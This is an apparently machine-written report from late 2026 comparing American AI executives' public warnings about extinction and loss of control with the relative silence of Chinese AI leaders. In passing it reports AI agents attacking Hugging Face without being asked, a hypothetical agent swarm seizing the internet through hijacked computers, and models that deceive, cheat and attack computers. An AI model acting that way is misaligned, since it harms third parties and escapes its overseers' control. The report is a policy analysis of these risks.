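# Public discussion of AI existential risk in China's technology industry, compared with the debate among US executives

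## What is being compared, and who are the people involved?

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United States argue in public about whether AI could escape human control or even end humanity, while their counterparts in China almost never do. The difference was plainest in mid-September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed him. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called this agreement between competitors "rare" in the headline of *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). The heads of the large Chinese AI companies said nothing comparable. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, relaying a report by the US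 broadcaster CNBC, described Chinese firms as far quieter about the dangers than their American rivals in *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese developers had produced 16 new models in a single month.

This report compares what company leaders in the two countries say in public. The two governments' positions were closer that September than the executives' were, since President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax" and China's foreign ministry called them "fearmongering". Companies that say little about the risks may still work on safety. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter of the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, Channing Lee (2026) judges that Chinese firms do real safety work but discuss little of it in public. Lee cites a press report that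 DeepSeek tests its own models for the most serious risks but does not release the results.

### The terms of the argument

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In September 2026, three researchers at Anthropic warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Amodei gives the example of a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks such a swarm could exist within six to twelve months. He extrapolates from an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, without being asked to.

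Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, with less and less human involvement. In a simple case, a model writes and tests the code for training its successor. Amodei believes this process has driven a sharp acceleration across the industry since about summer 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late November 2026. Amodei uses "pacing" in his title to mean deliberately slowing the development of such models so that safety work can keep up. He says training and technical progress would continue.

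American executives tend to connect these ideas in a sequence in which AI speeds up the building of AI, people lose control of the process, and the result could be an irreversible catastrophe. But a person can accept one step and doubt the next, for example by treating runaway agents as a serious security problem that warrants rules and emergency plans while regarding extinction as far-fetched. The distinction matters for China because President Xi Jinping himself mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, as Kyle Chan (2026) points out in *China is scared of AI*, but neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies speak of AI as an existential threat to humanity.

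### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually concerns unintended harm, such as a model that misbehaves, and "security" concerns enemies, such as hackers or spies. Lee argues that having one word for both makes it harder to distinguish between dangerous frontier models, public safety and the security of the regime than it is in American policy debates.

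According to Lee, a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, sorted the risks of AI into six categories, starting with political security: hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) goes further, arguing that for Beijing, ideological control and regime security are the core of "AI safety". On this view, a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about the Tiananmen massacre is an *anquan* failure, as is an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

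Rogue AI can itself become a matter of public order. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the reporter Lily Kuo imagines that if humans could not stop a machine, Beijing would cut the power, black out the internet and detain whoever was responsible. In the same newspaper, Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart.

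A Chinese official or executive who promises "safe" AI may mean reliable censorship, protection against hackers, a model that obeys its operators, or all three, which makes it hard to compare the two countries. Lee raises the same difficulty about Xi's call to keep AI under "human control", and asks whose control Xi means. These overlapping meanings may let an engineer raise the danger of runaway AI under an officially approved heading, but they may also bring the subject into an area that the security agencies regard as their own.

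### The companies

Four of the Chinese companies are start-ups. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a cheap model that matched American ones; its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and is led by Yang Zhilin, who returned to China from the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a product by the American coding company Cursor turned out to be based on a Kimi model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is led by Yan Junjie, whom The Wire China profiled in *MiniMax's Moment* (2025). It sells multimedia tools to consumers, whereas Z.ai mostly serves businesses. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Malay Mail's *As China's 'AI Tigers' go public, analysts warn of mounting costs* (2026).

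Three more are large internet companies with AI divisions. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which Airbnb has used for customer service. Tencent runs the messaging platform WeChat, with 1.4 billion monthly users, and employs the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu as its chief AI scientist. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, offers the chatbot Doubao and the video generator Seedance. Huawei is included mainly for its Ascend chips. DeepSeek is trying to move its models to these chips as American chips become harder to get.

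According to the Swedish version of CNBC's report, Chinese firms concentrate more on applications than on superhuman intelligence. That description is too simple for Z.ai. One of its executives told the columnist Catherine Thorbecke that the company's mission since its founding had been artificial general intelligence, meaning computer systems with humanlike cognition. A company with that goal cannot easily treat the American worries as applying only to other companies' technology.

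Most of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. This openness and low prices help make the models popular. Fortune (2026) found that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers. This popularity brings in little money, and Chinese start-ups have fewer potential investors than American ones, so they have to show commercial results early. Chinese developers also need the state's goodwill to get equipment. Egypt Independent, citing Reuters and its anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had each obtained conditional permission from Beijing to buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips.

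### Who could speak

Chinese founders and chief executives are the natural counterparts of Amodei, Altman and Musk, and this report tries to explain their silence on existential risk. Others in China do discuss it. Engineers at the same companies write blogs and post on forums. Academics, some of whom advise the state, have taken part in international initiatives on AI safety, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Lee thinks this community has far less institutional influence than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

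Officials also take part in the discussion. Some put control of AI first and others its rapid adoption, and a chief executive has to keep on good terms with both groups. Lee places two bodies in the first group: the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party-state body that regulates online content, algorithms and public AI services. The second group includes the planning commission and the industry ministry, which are trying to spread AI through the economy. The official target is for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027. The division is rough, since the industry ministry also helped write the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

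### How far behind the Chinese models are

Analysts often measure the gap by how many months earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's current level. The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In the most recent comparison, Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It also reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

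Other measures give smaller gaps. Earlier in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at only 3 percent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, but that figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broader index, the leading American model had 65 points in late November and the leading Chinese one 47. A lag of half a year or slightly more is a fair working figure for late 2026, though it depends a good deal on the test.

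Chinese executives and scientists openly admit that China lags behind the US in AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap "may actually be widening", and The Decoder reported that Yao of Tencent thought catching up would take three to five years. Part of the reason is that US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. One analyst estimates that developers using domestic chips need two to four times as much computing power to train a model. Tang's and Yao's remarks are unflattering to a national priority, which shows that Chinese AI leaders do not avoid every awkward subject.

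The lag may also affect what they believe. Chan argues that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement but expect runaway progress to be a long way off because they are short of computing power. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, says many in Washington want a larger US lead before they feel comfortable with pacing. A slowdown can therefore look very different to a leading company than to one trying to catch up.

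### Four things that "restricted" can mean

The claim that China "restricts" discussion of AI extinction can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

A blanket legal ban on discussing AI existential risk is hard to reconcile with Chinese press coverage from September 2026. David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report, carried by the state outlet Guangming Online, about the Anthropic researchers' warning. A few days later, the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) wrote of "AI doomsday risk" in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026). Chinese law does require providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability, and officials could interpret that wording very broadly.

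Censors can also remove particular texts while still allowing discussion of the subject. Wang lists deleted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. These cases show that criticism touching on AI can be removed, but none of them is about extinction.

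Self-censorship means leaving something unsaid for fear of punishment, without being ordered to. It is seldom visible, but Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, acknowledged it in a September 2026 blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. He began to describe a future in which AI brings about communism, then wrote, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the post was still online five days later, and Chinese media had covered it sympathetically. Liu stopped when he reached the political system, but he wrote quite openly about machines that might surpass people and an arms race he felt unable to leave.

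Finally, few people may want to speak. Some may sincerely think the danger is remote or exaggerated, as Chan suggests. Others may see nothing to gain. Lee observes that a Chinese developer worries more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which can lose it future business, than about a distant capability threshold. A change in the incentives would remove this commercial caution but not the disbelief.

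An executive who is afraid to discuss AI risk and one who is unconvinced by it may both stay silent, so outsiders can't tell them apart by their silence alone. The later sections test each of the four meanings against other evidence: the text of the rules, the record of deletions, what happened to people who did speak, and what Chinese researchers say abroad or in closed meetings.

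## How did US executives come to argue about extinction in public?

The quick agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk in September 2026 followed more than a decade of public warnings. In February 2015, ten months before launching OpenAI with Musk and others, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Superintelligence* (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2023) recounts that he used the two-part post to explain why people should fear such systems and why governments should regulate them. That June he said that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first.

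Musk was already known for such warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone them down. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world by pushing into AI.

### The 2023 statement and the quieter years after it

By early 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Altman was describing the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us". Vox's *OpenAI wants to build systems smarter than us* contrasted that remark with the company's fast pace of releases. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

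Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed. So did hundreds of researchers, including some Chinese academics and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Few executives of the largest technology companies joined them, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did. The Center said that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks of AI, and that it hoped to make this easier. Some American experts evidently felt pressure to keep quiet in 2023, even though they faced no state censor.

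The executives then sounded more optimistic for a while. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, mentioned only one drawback, upheaval in the labour market. A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer".

Amodei changed his emphasis again in January 2026. In a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also asked people to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about it. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this warning against "doomerism" discredits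 anyone who states the danger more plainly than Amodei does.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees across the industry took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement that more than 1,100 of them signed. They warned that companies close to automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

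The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Google responded only that it was committed to developing AI safely. OpenAI went further and wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

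The employees asked for the ability to slow down later and did not use the word "extinction". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi thinks they were wise not to state the full scale of the danger, because this let people with quite different views of it sign. For the same reason, we can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees fear extinction.

### Amodei's plan and the demand on China

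In September Amodei went from asking for the option of a slowdown to proposing one. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

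Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same access as an employee so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expects this to need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the US and other democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

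*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making machinery to China, fight smuggling, and curb Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against the theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. He wanted these measures so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". The head of a Chinese AI company could hardly endorse the whole essay, because it calls for cutting off his own supply of chips.

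Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the full plan, and Musk did not name any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Hassabis also expressed support, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

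Within days Altman gave a longer explanation in a statement, which The Free Press Journal covered in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He named two catastrophes to avoid: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and one person or company using AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He said OpenAI now draws up a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. He wanted companies to start such measures without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law.

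### The essays of 30 November

By late November the two men disagreed mainly about who should enforce a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a US law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. It would let public agencies or licensed auditors block a dangerous model, and would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

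Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security during the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but not all, of the lost time. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

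A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Altman and Brockman also rejected gradually handing control to AI. "I don't want to be a Labrador," Altman said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

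Their proposal gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

Some people more worried than either executive find all this too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi also thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay ahead.

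The vocabulary has changed since 2015 and 2023. In the 2026 documents, executives write mostly about losing control and give extinction less prominence. The bluntest statements about the end of humanity that autumn came from researchers at Anthropic.

### The dissenters

Zuckerberg has never shared the alarm. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". On the day the employees' letter appeared, he complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although his own chief scientist had just signed the letter, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted.

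He and the signatories also disagree about the remedy. Earlier in July, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had backed a letter that presented open-weight models as the path to safety. Anthropic did not sign it. In a response recorded by the software developer Willison, Amodei warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights.

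Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. He has also said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, and in July 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with other companies to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools. He seems to think that AI has hazards, as other machines do, and that engineers can deal with them.

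President Trump objects mainly because of China. On 13 September he rejected the slowdown and said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, according to the Portuguese-language account in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). He added that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with his instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had made the same case, arguing that "every month counts" because the US was only six to nine months ahead.

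80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks and replies that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and that Chinese developers depend on American chips. If Washington controls those chips, it has more time to spare than Sacks assumes. Amodei likewise demands export controls to protect the American lead during a slowdown. But he told CBS News that the hardest dilemma would arise if China and other adversaries refused to slow down too. This is why American appeals for caution so often come with proposals to hold China back.

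### What makes the argument possible

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most of what these executives say, because it prevents the government from punishing people for their opinions about AI. Executives have openly contradicted the president. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Trump insisted on winning, Altman responded indirectly: "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho."

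A US administration can still threaten an AI company's business. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any legal purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Zvi's *AI #156 Part 1* describes how the Pentagon then threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", like Huawei. Zvi's *AI #162* reports that a judge issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March. The dispute was about terms of use, not warnings of extinction, but Anthropic was able to take on the military in court and keep publishing essays.

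Some of the companies also exist because their founders feared AI. Lawfare writes that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the technology's downsides seriously enough. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. A company that justifies itself this way has to keep talking about the danger.

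Such talk also helps Anthropic hire. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Employees can leave and criticise their former employers. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He soon gave interviews on Fox and CNN. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania took the interviews as a sign that the issue had moved beyond the internet. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

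Journalists and politicians then put questions that executives find hard to ignore. Reporters asked the White House press secretary about the 2023 statement, and Amodei testified to a Senate committee that July. After the warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September 2026, members of Congress called for new rules. Hearings do not always produce candid answers, however. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, when Huang testified around the start of December, he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall.

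Competition also keeps the exchange going. When Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI would have looked less careful if it had not done the same. The companies are also competing to define the rules, and a chief executive who says nothing leaves that to his rivals. Amodei wants Congress to set the rules, while Altman and Brockman suggest a measure that OpenAI already uses.

### Limits on what Americans say

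Employment contracts have silenced people in the US too. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer. The Hill quotes their complaint that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation.

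Some of this caution remained two years later. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of the employees' letter (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. These figures come from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures saved on the day the letter came out.

Many of the most powerful American executives have avoided the subject. Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation when a television interviewer asked him about extinction in June 2023, but he did not answer the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy praised the benefits of generative AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence.

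The US executives who speak publicly about extinction mostly run laboratories whose stated aim is to build AI that surpasses people. Alibaba and Tencent are more like Amazon and Meta, and the two countries differ less when companies of this kind are compared. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are more like OpenAI and Anthropic, so the silence of these three Chinese companies is harder to explain by the type of company.

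### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have suspected since at least the 2023 statement that the warnings serve the companies' interests. A product that might end the world sounds more powerful than one that makes mistakes, and talk of extinction can distract from the harm that AI already does. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Others suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025.

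Events in 2026 gave the critics more grounds for criticism. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay, and its listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, eleven days before he published the second essay. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. In *AI #191*, Zvi judged it weaker than a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought the company's first explanations made matters worse. Amodei's proposed curbs on chips and distillation would also hurt the Chinese developers whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's.

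The Algorithmic Bridge replies that Altman held these views in 2015, when he had nothing at stake. This is only a weak defense, because he was about to co-found an AI company and, as his joke that June shows, expected such companies to do well.

A better argument against the claim that extinction warnings are advertising is that the heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have played the risk down, although they too would have reason to spread fear if it helped technology companies sell their products. Altman and Amodei also sounded more optimistic in 2023 and 2024, as their companies grew and they had more to sell. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill with binding safety rules, which is odd if they wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Their opposition does fit a simpler suspicion that they would rather talk about risk than be bound by law.

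The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas this debate is happening in front of a public that distrusts the industry. Anthropic had been promoting the leaked bill out of public view, which weakens his point. The companies can also point to delays they accepted out of caution. OpenAI reports that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed its next model. But these are the companies' own accounts, and a delay does less harm to the leaders in a race than to those behind them.

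Marketing explains the staff's behaviour least well. Coxon gave up his job and pledged to give away his shares, and more than a thousand employees asked for tools that could one day slow their own work. Amodei may sincerely fear AI and also prefer remedies that suit Anthropic. Self-interest probably explains the choice of remedies better than it explains the fear. The dissenters also have interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown or under tighter export controls, and Meta competes with the laboratories that Zuckerberg accuses of gloom.

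## What have Chinese executives and researchers said in public?

Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent all declined to comment when CNBC asked them in September 2026 about the warnings from Silicon Valley, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*.

This is thin evidence on its own, because press offices turn down questions for many reasons. CNBC was asking about statements by competitors, and one of them, Anthropic, had recently accused two of these companies of copying. NDTV Profit reports that in February Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Moonshot may therefore have had a reason not to praise the caution of Anthropic's Amodei, whatever it thought of his views.

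Across the industry, senior Chinese AI executives have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Hajdari (2026) observed in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the Chinese government had not shown any wish to slow down either when US employees published their letter in July. Some of the same companies have been much more open about China's lag behind the US. In January 2026, people from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai made gloomy public forecasts, as Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported.

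### Founders who dismissed the warnings

The heads of some smaller companies did talk to CNBC, and they were unimpressed by the public debate about AI risk. Ray Von runs OpenPie, a Tencent-backed start-up that helps companies use AI safely on their internal data. He considers the debate exaggerated and said China pays little attention to it because American executives have said such things before. He added that they should just do it, presumably meaning slow down.

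Von thinks the debate distracts from a more ordinary problem. It seems to him that companies using AI have become more productive but have not yet seen quick profits or lower costs. Alex Lu, the founder of LSY Consulting, called Anthropic's statements marketing. According to wallstreet-online, Lu said that Chinese companies care less about having the most impressive model than about using AI, and that a central difficulty is hallucination, when a model gives invented answers.

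Both men say their customers have other problems, which may be true whether or not Amodei is right. Neither man's reported remarks address whether a swarm of agents could escape human control. Both work on applying AI in business, so their views are a poor guide to what Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek or Yang Zhilin of Moonshot thinks about the models his own company trains.

Renjie Guo, the founder and chief executive of another Chinese technology company, questioned the Americans' motives. Dagens PS reports that he told CNBC that US companies had issued their warnings just when Chinese companies had built superior AI, and that he did not believe this was a coincidence. The timing supports him less than he suggests, because Altman and Musk were warning about superhuman AI a decade earlier, when no Chinese laboratory threatened them. Chinese models also still trailed American ones by about half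 a year in late 2026. Guo has a better case against the demands that came with the warnings, since Amodei did ask for tighter controls on chips for China.

A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models gave another reason for rejecting a slowdown. He told Nikkei Asia that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit. Someone could hold this view and still fear runaway agents, because the objection is to letting two American companies decide how fast everyone else may develop AI.

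Open optimism about AI has a longer history among Chinese executives. In August 2019 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, shared a stage with Musk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Musk worried that computers would leave people far behind, and Ma replied that he did not see AI as a threat. At that time an American executive could warn about AI in front of a Chinese audience, with a Chinese executive openly disagreeing.

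Many in the industry may not be interested in existential risk. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua University, told The New York Times that the industry often ignores discussions of it. He said people there still consider AI to be at a very early stage and concentrate on capabilities and innovation. His remarks appear in Russian in Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*. His account is one researcher's impression, but someone in his field would be likely to notice if companies took up the subject.

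### DeepSeek's warning at Wuzhen

The clearest exception among the leading developers came from DeepSeek, ten months before the American calls for pacing. In November 2025, six well-known technology companies from Hangzhou appeared at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Five of the founders attended, but Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, also known as Victor Chen.

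According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), Chen gave technology companies a different duty in each of three periods. He expected the next three to five years to be a "honeymoon" in which people use AI to solve harder and harder problems, and said companies should help everyone benefit. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should become "whistle-blowers" who tell society which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace human labour so widely that it destabilised the social order. Companies would then have to be "guardians" who keep people safe and help to rebuild society.

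He denied that this was alarmist. He argued that earlier inventions were tools that human intelligence used, whereas AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass people, so it might not create enough new jobs to replace those it destroyed.

Chen was mainly talking about unemployment and social upheaval. He did not describe machines that resist being shut down, and Geopolitechs records nothing from him about extinction. But he shared the premise of the American warnings, an independent intelligence greater than our own. He went on to discuss jobs, where an American listener might have expected him to ask whether people could control such an intelligence. His timetable is also much longer than Amodei's. Chen would have companies start warning about jobs in the early 2030s, while Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could exist within a year.

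The other founders on stage talked about their own fields. Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree explained why data from different robots are hard to combine, and Han Bicheng of BrainCo described the difficulty of decoding brain signals. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, moderated the session. Geopolitechs does not report a response from any of them to Chen's warning.

Chen was representing his company in front of an audience, so his words carry more weight than a personal blog post, such as the one his colleague Liu Shengyu wrote about superhuman AI in September 2026. It is less clear whether Liang agrees with either of them. He chose to send Chen, and DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, so the company probably had some idea of what Chen would say. But letting a researcher raise a subject commits a chief executive to much less than signing an essay does.

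### What the scientists say

Chinese scientists have been much more direct than the executives. In June 2025, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, spoke of "existential risks" from AI. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he warned. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements compiled by MIRI, a US research institute that is deeply worried about human extinction.

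Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further in July 2023, when he briefed diplomats from China and other major powers at the United Nations Security Council. According to MIRI, he said that AI might replace people and cause "the extinction of humankind", and that this danger existed in both the near and the distant future. Few American executives have described the risk more bluntly.

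Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that year, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. In 2024 Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua expert on public policy, co-wrote an article with Hinton and Bengio in the journal Science, warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Some of these scientists also meet foreign colleagues in expert dialogues.

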